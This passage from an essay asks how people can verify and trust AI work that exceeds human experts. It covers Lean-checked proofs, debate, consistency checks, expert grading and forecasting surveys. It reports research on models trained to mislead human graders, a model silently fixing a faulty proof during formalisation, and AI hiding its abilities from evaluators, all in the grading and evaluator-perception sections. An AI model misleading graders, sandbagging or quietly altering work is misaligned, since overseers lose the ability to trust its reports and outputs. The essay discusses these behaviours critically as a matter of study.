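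People still have to check that the code proves the right thing. Someone who wanted to prove Goldbach's conjecture, but wrote "the sum of two whole numbers" instead of "the sum of two primes", would get a valid proof of something trivial. People also have to check that the author hasn't added an axiom that assumes the conclusion, or used Lean's keyword "sorry", which tells the program to accept a gap. These checks usually take far less work than reading the proof.

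A recent proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, shows that checking a proof can be very different from understanding it. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on November 20, 2026, after working on it with Claude. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, it consists of 17 million lines of Lean code. Reading one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days. The day after the release, the organisation that develops Lean and another that supports its shared library certified that the statement and the proof were correct. A later article, Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, conflicts with this, reporting that nobody outside the team had yet confirmed that the code states the real problem. Alpöge admitted that he wasn't yet an expert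 in the parts that Claude had worked out.

Five physicists were in a similar position when OpenAI asked them to assess a proof about Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. OpenAI said in October that an unreleased model had proved that the theory has a sound mathematical basis, which is the first half of a famous open problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the physicists checked that about a million lines of Lean code matched the problem and declared themselves satisfied on November 10. They said "we do not claim to fully understand" the accompanying 1,147-page written proof.

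### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

A written proof and its Lean version can differ, as happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for settling whether an idealised three-dimensional fluid that starts out moving smoothly always stays smooth or can blow up, meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. The official problem has four versions. Versions A and B require a proof that smooth flow lasts forever, while C and D require a proof that it can break down and allow an outside force to push the fluid.

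OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on September 8, 2026, claims to prove statements C and D of the problem. About 10,000 AI agents, all running an unreleased model, worked in parallel and produced a proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest and creates a vortex that shrinks and speeds up without limit, although its energy stays finite. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and verifying it.

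Quanta Magazine reported that mathematicians were soon fairly confident in the result, largely because of the Lean check. They had much more trouble with the 166-page written version. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), the mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano says, "The paper is not written for humans."

In October, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compared the two versions and found that the Lean code doesn't follow the written proof. At one point, the written proof limits the size of a function's first *m* derivatives, or rates of change, by using *m* + 4 derivatives of another function. The Lean code needs *m* + 5, so it proves a weaker result. At another point, both the bound and the argument for it differ. Bastounis and colleagues say the Lean check doesn't show that the written proof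 is right, but they don't claim that the proof is wrong.

They also show how easily a translation can hide a mistake. They gave GPT-6 Astra a true theorem, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, with a faulty proof that factorises the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². When *x* is 0, those factors give −1, but the expression equals 1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and produced a valid proof. Lean therefore confirmed the theorem without revealing the error in the original argument.

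Bastounis and colleagues also prove that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, even harder than the halting problem. It is still possible to compare one paper with its Lean version, as they did.

The mismatch matters more to a mathematician who wants to use a lemma from the paper than to someone who wants to know whether the AI solved the problem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution. OpenAI said its models might have found two different proofs.

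The Clay institute has not yet accepted the result. It said on September 11 that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be "deliberately unhurried", Hindustan Times reports. Its prize rules require a solution to have been in print for at least two years and to be generally accepted. OpenAI says it doesn't intend to claim the prize. On November 20, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, posted a paper claiming a blow-up with no outside force. They hadn't yet released a file of numerical data that a key step depends on, so nobody else could fully check the paper.

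If the task was to settle version C of the problem, the Lean code is strong evidence that AI did something no person had done. If the task was to explain to other mathematicians why fluids can blow up, the AI hasn't done that yet, and a person may still do it better.

### The 722 manuscripts

On October 6 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. They cover 372 families of related results and came from OpenAI's evaluation of the model on about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

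Many of the proofs, but not all, have Lean versions. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) reports that 162 manuscripts, or 22%, were verified in Lean, though no other source confirms this count. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative as saying that OpenAI published about half of the results without full verification. Both figures could be right, since one result may have several manuscripts.

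Less than a day later, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two related ones. OpenAI also revised 14 others. The three withdrawn on the first day were only 0.4% of the 722, but the share with serious errors could be much higher.

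Lean would reject a step with the wrong sign. But an AI system translating the paper into Lean might correct the sign without telling anyone, as GPT-6 Astra corrected the factors, and the error would remain in the written version. So somebody has to read the papers too. OpenAI consulted an independent group of mathematicians about how to release them, but the group has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Until more experts have gone through the papers, the ones without a Lean proof remain unverified claims.

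### Two systems that disagree

Without a complete proof, a weak judge can still get help from two stronger systems that disagree. Suppose two programs each carry out the same computation of a million steps and report different results. Ana could never do a million steps by hand, but she can find out who made a mistake:

1. She asks both programs for the exact state of the computation after step 500,000.
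2. If the two states match, the programs first disagree somewhere in the second half. If they don't match, the disagreement began in the first half.
3. She asks for the state in the middle of that half, and keeps halving in the same way.
4. After about 20 rounds, one step is left. The programs agree on the state before it and disagree on the state after it.
5. Ana carries out that single step herself.

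Twenty rounds are enough because halving a million 20 times leaves about one. A computation of a billion steps would take only ten more rounds.

This method establishes the right result only if at least one of the programs is honest and correct. If both make the same mistake, their results match, and Ana has no dispute to settle. If one goes wrong at step 300,000 and the other at step 800,000, she will find the earlier mistake and may wrongly accept the other program's result.

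Computer scientists have studied such exchanges since the 1980s under the name "interactive proofs". The basic version has only one powerful party, the prover, who may be lying. The verifier catches lies by asking random questions. For example, Ben says he can tell two brands of cola apart, but Ana can't. She tosses a coin to decide which to pour, hides the bottle, and asks him which it is. If he is guessing, his chance of being right 20 times in a row is about one in a million, so 20 right answers would make Ana almost certain that he has an ability she lacks. In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that a verifier with limited time can use random questions to check any answer that a computer could find with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computer took.

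In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue over a question in front of a human judge. They hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie. A judge who can't assess a whole argument may still be able to assess the one step on which the debaters disagree. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites a later proof by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras that debate can work for a broad class of problems that the judge couldn't solve alone.

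Experiments give this idea some support. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had language models argue about stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. But the debaters could quote from the story, so the judges had firm evidence. Many arguments about policy or medicine don't reduce to one step that a judge can check. A dishonest debater can also make its case so long and complicated that the honest one can't find the mistake.

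### Consistency checks

A verifier can sometimes show that a system is wrong without knowing the right answer. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr did this by looking for sets of answers that can't all be true.

For example, suppose neither player in a chess game can castle any more. Mirroring the position from left to right gives the pieces equivalent moves, so a program should give White the same chance of winning in both positions. If it gives 70% for one and 40% for the other, at least one estimate is off by 15 percentage points or more, because no number is closer than that to both. A beginner can discover this error without knowing which estimate is better.

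Fluri and colleagues found that a chess program much stronger than any person gave opposing evaluations to equivalent positions. They also found that GPT-4, when forecasting sports records, sometimes predicted that a record would get worse over time, which can't happen. In another test, an AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a serious crime to his record.

A system can pass every consistency check and still be useless. A chess program that gives White a 50% chance in every position treats mirror images alike, but its estimates don't show who is winning. Consistency checks can find mistakes, and they become more valuable as answers get harder for people to judge, but they can't show that a system is right or that it is better than a person.

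### Tests without an answer key

Marro and colleagues combine debate with a search for errors in order to rank AI systems on questions that people may be unable to answer. They define an answer as "critique-resilient" if nobody manages to show that it contains a specific error. The test works as follows:

1. One model writes a question and its own answer. The other models look for errors in that answer or for flaws in the question. If a criticism holds up, the question is dropped.
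2. Another model answers the question.
3. The model that wrote the question either accepts this answer or points to a specific error in it, such as a step that doesn't follow or a counterexample.
4. The two models can debate the criticism, and other models then vote on it. People decide only if the vote isn't unanimous.

A statistical formula turns the results into scores. If an answering model has strength β and a question has difficulty θ, the chance that the model's answer survives is 1/(1 + e^−(β − θ)). A model whose strength equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance, and one that is two units stronger has an 88% chance. Fitting the formula to the wins and losses gives estimates of both β and θ, so nobody has to decide in advance how hard a question is.

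Marro and colleagues tried this with eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, in 44 areas of mathematics. The models wrote 352 questions and gave 2,464 answers. People with master's degrees or doctorates in mathematics or computer science spent about 90 hours settling disputes. The resulting ranking of the models was close to those from ordinary mathematics competitions, with a rank correlation of 0.82 to 0.85 (1 would mean the same order). Scores from some of the questions also correctly predicted 92% of the outcomes on the others, compared with 65% for always predicting the more common outcome.

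The human judges could still understand the mathematics, so the experiment didn't directly test whether people can judge work they don't understand. Marro and colleagues imitated that situation by replacing the human judges with weak models. Even GPT-3.5, by far the worst at answering the questions, produced almost the same ranking. This is good evidence that a weak judge can settle narrow disputes, at least when the stronger systems haven't been trained to deceive it.

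As Marro and colleagues acknowledge, an answer that survives may still be wrong. In a later check of pairs of surviving answers to the same question, about 4% of the pairs were judged to contradict each other, so at least one answer in each of those pairs was wrong, though no critic had proved it. A stronger critic might find such errors later. The method also needs subjects where critics can point to a specific mistake, which is often possible in mathematics and programming but much less so in creative writing or policy. Finally, Marro and colleagues compared AI models only with one another. Comparing them with people would require people to answer the questions too.

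### Errors in the answer key

Most tests still rely on an answer key, and errors in the key lower the best systems' scores the most. Suppose a test has 100 questions and the key is wrong on five of them. A system that answers every question correctly scores 95%, while a system that has memorised the key, errors included, scores 100%. The people who wrote the key would also score 100% if marked against it, so the perfect system would appear slightly worse than human experts.

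Such error rates are realistic. Faults have been found in FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified, and *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) estimated that 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, for years one of the most widely used tests of language models, contain an error. On a test like that, the difference between scores of 93% and 95% may be due more to errors in the answer key than to the systems' abilities.

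Examiners can recheck every question where a strong system's answer differs from the key. In the example, this would uncover all five errors, because the perfect system's answers differ from the key on exactly those questions. A real system may make some of the same mistakes as the people who wrote the key, particularly if it was trained on texts that repeat a common misconception. If the examiners recheck only the questions where the answers differ, they will miss these shared errors.

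### Graders whom a wrong answer can persuade

Without an answer key, people may have to grade the answers themselves, and a convincing wrong answer can mislead them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues studied models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that rewards a model for answers that people prefer. Graders had three to ten minutes to judge each answer. The training made the models better at convincing the graders but no better at the tasks. The rate at which graders accepted wrong answers rose by 24% for questions about long passages and by 18% for programming problems.

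These were small models by today's standards, and graders with more time might have caught more mistakes. But Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues found a similar danger with a stronger model in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025). People took a quiz while a language model, or another person who was paid for success, tried to talk them into particular answers. The model was more persuasive whether it argued for right answers or wrong ones, and people's scores fell when it argued for wrong ones.

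On a test that relies on people's approval, an AI can therefore score higher by becoming more persuasive without becoming more capable. The risk is smaller when graders decide whether one specific criticism is right, as in the test by Marro and colleagues, than when they give an overall impression of a long answer.

### Experts as graders

GDPval, a test OpenAI introduced in 2025, compares AI systems with professionals in 44 occupations across nine large sectors of the American economy. Experienced professionals wrote tasks based on their real work, such as preparing a legal brief or a nursing care plan, and supplied their own finished work. Other experts from the same occupation compare that work with an AI system's, without knowing which is which, and say which is better or call it a tie.

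When OpenAI introduced the test in September 2025, the best system, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in just under 48% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for its GPT-5.2 that December and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. These figures compare the AI with one professional at a time, not with the best person in the occupation. Graders still preferred the professional's work to GPT-5.4's in about one comparison in six.

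The graders also disagree. In the original study, two experts comparing the same pair of results agreed only 71% of the time. Some of the disagreement may be a matter of taste, and some probably comes from mistakes that one expert noticed and the other missed. Averaging over many comparisons reduces the effect of random differences between graders, but it can't correct a mistake that most experts in a field would make.

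An automated judge that learns from experts has the same limitation. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Forum AI adjusts such judges until their verdicts match those of human experts. In a trial on AI answers about the news, its judge scored 0.86 out of 1 for agreement with the experts' consensus on whether an answer was neutral. The experts' agreement with one another was 0.72 on a different scale, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Such a judge can grade far more answers than people can, but if it detected something that all the experts had missed, the adjustments would treat this as an error.

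GDPval's graders could mostly have done the work themselves. If an AI system's work became much better than theirs, they might prefer it without being able to tell how much better it was, or they might mistake an unfamiliar improvement for an error.

### What an evaluator cannot perceive

In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) states this difficulty as a theorem. An evaluator has to treat things the same way if she can't tell them apart. Mahran asks what she can learn about a system that makes finer distinctions than she does.

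Suppose Ana hears every sound as the nearest note on a piano. In what Mahran calls the echo test, she plays a sound, and the machine has to answer with one that she can't distinguish from it. There are two cases:

- The machine can't distinguish two notes that Ana hears as different, for example C and C sharp. It has to give the same answer to both, so once she has tried both, it has failed at least once.
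- The machine makes all of Ana's distinctions, and perhaps many finer ones. It can pass every time, and she can't tell whether it hears just as well as she does or a hundred times better.

Passing the test shows that the machine hears at least as finely as Ana, but not how much more finely. Mahran proves that no other test Ana can grade could show more about how well the machine can tell things apart. Asking harder questions or giving the machine better tools wouldn't help, because the limit is Ana's own hearing.

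The theorem assumes that the machine keeps no memory between questions. It also covers only the ability to tell things apart, which a task may require but which is never enough by itself. A tape recorder would pass the echo test by playing back each sound, but it can't compose a tune.

Mahran is mainly concerned with AI systems that hide what they can do. If a system makes finer distinctions than its evaluator, it can imitate a weaker system perfectly, so no test of its behaviour can prove that it lacks an ability. An AI that does worse than a person at some task is therefore a counterexample to the universal claim only if it was performing as well as it could.

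Evaluators can extend what they perceive. With an electronic tuner, Ana could see differences in pitch that she can't hear. In the cola test, she couldn't taste the difference between the drinks, but she could read the labels on the bottles. Several evaluators can also do better together than any one of them alone if each notices differences the others miss. The limit matters less for outcome-settled tasks such as chess, and for judgement-settled tasks such as comedy, where a difference that no audience could notice hardly counts as a difference in quality.

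Mahran's limit matters most when there is a real difference that nobody can see yet. A doctor may be unable to tell which of two treatment plans is better until patients have lived with the results for ten years. If an AI wrote one plan and a leading specialist wrote the other, a panel might call them equal even though one would save many more lives. The panel would not know about its mistake because, as Mahran points out, a pass from an evaluator who misses important differences looks the same as a pass from one who doesn't.

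## In what sense is the verdict a matter of belief?

Suppose a panel of doctors can't tell which of two treatment plans is better, and one of them still insists that the AI's plan is. Her colleagues may reply that this is "just a matter of belief". People use that phrase in at least four senses:

- *Uncertain.* The claim could still turn out to be false, like a forecast of rain.
- *Taken on someone's word.* The believer relies on other people who have seen the evidence, as most of us do for the distance to the Sun.
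- *Dependent on a choice of concept.* People agree on the facts but not on which word fits them, as when they argue about whether Pluto is a planet.
- *Held without evidence.* The believer has nothing to go on, or would keep the belief whatever happened.

The arguments about machine superiority show that the verdict is uncertain, that most people would have to take someone's word for it, and that it depends partly on a choice of concept. None of them shows that anyone who believes the verdict must do so without evidence.

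### Uncertainty is not faith

The black-box proof shows that no finite set of questions can make an observer certain that a system is always right. Nobody can be certain that all copper conducts electricity either, because physicists have tested only a tiny share of the world's copper. They don't hold the claim on faith, because they have tested copper under many conditions and would revise the claim if a pure sample failed to conduct. Laplace's rule also gives the claim about copper a probability of zero if the claim covers an unlimited number of samples, so that result doesn't count against AI in particular.

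The universal claim is the same sort of claim as a scientific generalisation, such as that copper conducts, but at present it is poorly supported. Pieces of copper are much alike, and physicists have a theory that explains why they conduct. Frying an egg is very different from proving a theorem, and nobody has a theory that explains why a system that can do both should be able to do everything else. Europeans had similarly weak grounds for believing that all swans were white before they saw black ones in Australia.

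Maguire and colleagues agree that certainty is the wrong standard for recognising intelligence. They point out that all human communication to date amounts to a finite string of symbols, so if finite evidence couldn't reveal intelligence, nobody could ever have recognised it in anyone else. They cite the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who notes that people regularly decide that others have minds after a few minutes of conversation. A fairly small amount of information must therefore be enough to make a person reasonably sure.

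Two people may agree that a system beats every expert at 99% of tasks but disagree about whether to call it superintelligent. No experiment will settle that, because they disagree about the concept. According to the human-standard argument, people's judgement is also part of what success means in comedy and literary translation. But once the tasks, the people and the terms of the comparison are specified, evidence counts for or against the claim in the ordinary way.

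### Other minds and the problem of the criterion

Turing discussed the belief that other people think, which everyone holds without being able to prove it. In reply to Jefferson's demand that a machine feel emotions, he said that by this standard the only way to be sure that another man thinks is to *be* that man. He wrote that instead of arguing about this continually, people usually have "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

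A verdict about performance depends less on such a convention, because anyone can see who won a chess game. But people who test other people rely on a similar assumption. A driving examiner who watches a learner for 40 minutes assumes that the learner would also recognise a stop sign with a sticker on it, because people who can drive through traffic nearly always can. This assumption comes from long experience of people, and it is much less safe for AI systems, as KataGo's losses to the ring trap showed. Someone could politely grant that a machine thinks and still have no reason to assume that, if it has one ability, it also has the others that usually accompany it in people.

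The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm described a more general difficulty in *The Problem of the Criterion* (1973). He asked what we know and how we can tell whether we know something. Answering the first question seems to require a method for separating knowledge from error, but to check the method, we have to try it on cases where we already know the answer. A sceptic concludes that nobody can answer either question. A "methodist", in Chisholm's sense, starts from a method, and a "particularist" starts from particular cases. Chisholm was a particularist and admitted that his position begged the question.

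Testers face this problem when a strong AI system disagrees with the answer key. The system is wrong according to the key, but its past success may suggest that the key is wrong. Testers can follow Chisholm and start from cases that nobody seriously doubts, such as a patient's recovery or two factors that multiply to give 8,051, and use them to check both the key and the system. This doesn't refute the sceptic, but the sceptic's argument applies equally to human experts, so anyone who uses it to dismiss an AI's diagnoses would have to dismiss every doctor's as well.

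### How a novice can choose between experts

Few people will ever test an AI against the best human experts themselves, so they will have to rely on what others tell them. The philosopher Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. Suppose Ben is ill, and an AI and a leading specialist recommend different treatments. Goldman lists five sources of evidence that Ben could use:

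1. the arguments that each side gives
2. agreement from other experts
3. appraisals of the two rivals by other experts, including formal qualifications
4. the rivals' interests and biases
5. their track records

Experts can normally also judge a colleague by comparing the colleague's opinions with their own. If an AI's work is better than that of every human expert, this comparison becomes unreliable. The experts are then partly novices themselves, and when they disagree with the AI, they may be the ones who are mistaken.

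**Arguments.** Ben can't check most of what either side says about how a drug affects an enzyme. Goldman calls such statements *esoteric*, and those a novice can check *exoteric*. Ben might still notice that one side answers every objection while the other has no reply, and infer that the first probably knows more. Goldman warns against relying on quick, smooth replies, because a well-coached witness can give those without knowing much. The warning matters even more with a language model, which can be persuasive when wrong, as in the quiz experiment by Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues.

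**Agreement.** Suppose Ben thinks there is a 50% chance that the AI's treatment is the better one. A specialist then endorses it. She had an 80% chance of endorsing it if it is better and a 20% chance if it isn't, so Ben should now be 80% sure. If a second specialist, equally reliable, studies the case independently and agrees, Ben should be about 94% sure. But if the second specialist just repeats whatever the first one says, Ben should stay at 80%. Goldman compares this to a guru whose followers believe everything he believes, so more followers add no evidence. He also shows that the same can be true of followers who don't always agree. If the second specialist goes along with the first 40% of the time, whether she is right or wrong, his agreement is still worthless as evidence.

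This source works worst for an AI that exceeds everyone. Agreement among a thousand copies of the same model shows at most that the answer wasn't a random slip. Models from different companies have learned from much of the same text, so they may share mistakes too. Human specialists who endorse the AI's answer because they have come to trust the AI are like the guru's followers. Specialists who judge independently may reject an answer because it is better than theirs.

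Coady objects in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle about followers isn't true in general, and that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. The number of followers can certainly be evidence in some cases. If a thousand patients chose a doctor after checking her results, their number is evidence about her, but only because it reflects her results.

Goldman treats appraisals and qualifications as another form of agreement. Examiners pass a student who has mastered the methods they consider fundamental and believes what they consider the basic facts. An AI that passed every medical examination would have shown that it knows what the examiners know, but not that it knows more. If it had discovered that a standard treatment doesn't work, the examiners might mark it wrong for saying so.

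**Interests.** Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofits but only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of the difference could be because companies mainly fund studies of drugs they expect to do well. Ben can often find out who paid for a test of an AI, however advanced the AI is, so this kind of evidence remains fairly useful. It is less useful when a whole field has the same bias, because there may be no unbiased expert for comparison. It also helps Ben decide only whose claims to discount, not which system is better, since a company with every reason to exaggerate may still have built the better one.

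Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the novice's best source of evidence. It is also the source that holds up best when the expert is far more able than the novice. His example is a prediction that a solar eclipse will be visible from Santa Fe on a certain day in 2130. Only an expert can assess it today, but anyone there will be able to check it on the day. If someone's predictions of this kind keep coming true, a novice can infer that she has some special knowledge without knowing how she makes them. Similarly, Ben can tell that his flat is cool again after a repair without understanding air conditioning. Luck is an unlikely explanation for success when the expert had to choose from thousands of possible answers, as a doctor does when she picks a medicine.

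Researchers could check an AI's record in medicine this way even if no doctor could follow its reasoning. They could randomly assign 1,000 patients to the AI's recommendations and 1,000 to the specialists', and count how many in each group recover. Designing a fair trial takes expertise, and Ben would have to trust whoever designed it. But designing one takes much less skill than outdoing every specialist, and other people can check how well it was done.

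Track records also have limits. Some results take decades to appear. Goldman thinks that people trained by a proven expert will probably have comparable knowledge. That inference is less safe for a new version of an AI, because an update that improves some abilities can damage others. Most importantly, a track record is evidence about the kind of task it covers. Ben could have excellent reasons to believe that an AI chooses cancer treatments better than any specialist, but no reason to believe that it exceeds people at everything else.

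### Fluent answers and artificial authorities

Some critics think people are already too ready to believe what AI systems tell them. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, use the word "Epistemia" for what happens when plausible language replaces weighing evidence. The user feels she knows something without having judged it. A search engine gives her a list of documents to compare, whereas a language model gives her a single fluent answer that hides any differences between its sources.

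They also say that a model produces that answer by calculating a probability for each possible next word or part of a word, picking one, and repeating. In their view, nothing in this process distinguishes true continuations from false ones, and making the model larger improves its fluency without making it evaluate evidence.

Their warning about users is sound, but their conclusion about models is too strong. Developers can reward a model for writing programs that pass tests, which makes correct continuations more probable. How a system arrives at its answers doesn't determine how often they are right. If choosing one word after another regularly produces proofs that Lean accepts, it is a reliable way to find proofs, whether or not the system believes anything. Ben shouldn't treat fluency as evidence, but he may have other evidence, such as the system's track record.

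The philosopher Rico Hauswald has suggested that some AI systems could count as epistemic authorities. Roughly, an epistemic authority is a source that a person rightly regards as much better placed than she is to find the truth about some subject, and that can help her find it. Some definitions also require an authority to have beliefs and be able to give reasons. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, agrees with Hauswald that superior reliability may be enough.

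Others disagree. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that an AI can't have genuine expertise, however accurate its predictions. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, replies to Hauswald that language models can't be authorities because nobody can hold them accountable. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, sees a similar problem in research. On the widely accepted view, scientists who depend on work they can't check need to trust one another, and such trust requires agents who can be held to account.

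These objections concern what to call an AI and what sort of trust it deserves. They don't show that it is right less often than people. Nobody can hold a thermometer accountable, but it measures a fever better than a hand on the forehead. Accountability still matters as evidence of reliability. A surgeon who could lose her licence has a reason to be careful, so a patient who knows this has some reason to rely on her even without seeing her results.

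If an AI is an authority, people still have to decide how far to defer to it. Linda Zagzebski and other philosophers have argued that a person should let the verdict of a recognised human authority *replace* her own reasons. Lange calls the corresponding view about machines "AI Preemptionism". Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no medical questions correctly 95% of the time, Ana, who is a doctor, does so 70% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The probabilities are then as follows:

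| | How often this happens | Chance that the AI is right |
|---|---|---|
| Ana and the AI agree | 68% | about 98% |
| Ana and the AI disagree | 32% | about 89% |

Even when Ana and the AI disagree, she does best to go with the AI's answer, so preemptionism is right about what she should choose. But if she ignores her own reasons, she will be 95% sure in every case, which is too confident when they disagree and not confident enough when they agree.

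Lange rejects preemptionism, partly because a doctor who always defers may stop noticing the AI's mistakes and lose her own skill. He thinks Ana should add the AI's answer to her own reasons, and defer to it unless one of four conditions holds:

- The question lies outside the area in which people have validated the AI.
- There is evidence that the AI is biased or keeps making the same mistake.
- Another human or AI authority of comparable reliability disagrees.
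- Ana has evidence that the AI probably didn't consider, such as an allergy that the patient has only just mentioned.

This is sensible advice for present systems. It would be harder to follow with an AI that exceeded everyone, because no human authority would be comparably reliable, and only another AI could provide the disagreement. The condition about validated areas also explains why nobody should defer to an AI on *every* question just because it has a good record on some.

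### Acting on a claim without believing it

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen distinguished believing a claim from accepting it. In his sense, a person believes a claim if they are disposed to feel that it is true, which they can't directly control. They accept it if they adopt a policy of using it as a premise when deciding what to do or think, which they can choose to do. A defence lawyer may accept that her client is innocent and plan the case accordingly, whatever she privately believes. The theorem about accurate and trusted systems requires only acceptance, because trust there means assuming that a system is accurate.

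Bas van Fraassen drew a related distinction in *The Scientific Image* (1980). He argued that scientists who accept a theory commit themselves to working with it, but need to believe only that it is right about everything people can observe. They can accept a theory about electrons without believing that electrons exist. This distinction helps less with the universal claim, because people can usually observe a person doing better than an AI at a task. Someone who accepted the claim in van Fraassen's sense would still have to believe that no one will ever observe this, while acceptance in Cohen's sense doesn't require that belief.

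Suppose a bank's head of security thinks there is a 5% chance that criminals have an AI that surpasses every human at every way of breaking into computers. If they do, the AI will certainly carry out a break-in costing the bank £50 million, unless the bank spends £1 million on extra protection. The protection is worth buying if the chance is above 2%. She can therefore accept the claim that criminals have such an AI when she plans the bank's defences, even though she believes it is probably false.

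She shouldn't use the same premise to justify dismissing her human staff and leaving the bank's defence to an AI, because a decision needs more evidence when a mistake would do more harm. If the premise were wrong, the extra protection would have wasted £1 million, but dismissing the staff could leave the bank open to an attack that a person would have noticed.

### What surveys of researchers measure

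News reports sometimes give a date by which experts believe AI will beat people at everything. Many of these dates come from AI Impacts, which since 2016 has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. It asks them when there will be a 50% chance of one of two events. The first is "high-level machine intelligence", which VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* explains is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The second is "full automation of labour", which is reached when the same is true of every occupation.

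AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* (2026) gives the most recent results, from answers collected in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the new median dates, which the table compares with those of the two previous surveys.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 2060 | 2164 | about 104 years |
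| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024, published in 2026 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do every occupation too. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but in each survey it is more than half a century later.

*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that different participants answered the two questions, so no respondent was necessarily inconsistent. But AI Impacts says the questions have always produced very different answers, which makes chance an unlikely explanation, and the organisation doesn't know the cause. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, suggests that respondents may have expected people to keep AI out of at least one job. That would explain the gap, but those respondents would have been predicting what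 society will allow, when the question was about what machines will be able to do.

The wording may also affect the answers. Someone who reads "every task" may think of tests and programming problems, while someone who reads "every occupation" may picture a nurse or a plumber at work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the known limitations of expert surveys. If wording can move the median by 56 years, most respondents probably have no settled belief about the date and work out an answer when asked. A report that "experts expect AI to exceed people at every task by 2042" gives only one of two incompatible answers.

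According to Portfolio, only about 10% of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited replied, and those at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because their employers now publish less. The 1,580 answers are also not all independent evidence, because the respondents read many of the same papers. Goldman's warning about counting experts therefore applies to them too.

Their track record as forecasters is another reason for some caution. In the 2023 survey, the median forecast for AI solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was 27 years. Less than three years later, OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof. If mathematicians accept that proof, it would suggest that these researchers may have underestimated the speed of progress in mathematics, though it wouldn't refute their forecast, because a median allows a 50% chance that the event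 will come sooner.

All these questions are about the future, but an online poll in October 2026 asked about the present. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers, of whom 22.3% said that AGI already existed and 5.9%, or about six people, said that superintelligence did. The poll defined superintelligence as considerably surpassing the best human experts across a wide range of intellectual fields. That definition doesn't require surpassing people at every task, so even those six could consistently deny that any AI does.

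## Who has declared that machines match or exceed people, and on what grounds?

In 2026 several researchers and executives declared that machines had reached human level, and Elon Musk declared that they had surpassed it. None of them claimed that an AI exceeds people at every task. One declaration came with a stated standard and answers to objections, and another was a three-word post.

### The *Nature* commentary

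The most carefully argued declaration appeared in *Nature* in February. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and his colleagues Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that current language models already have general intelligence, using a common definition of it as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. On their account, a system needs both breadth, meaning abilities in several domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance in each.

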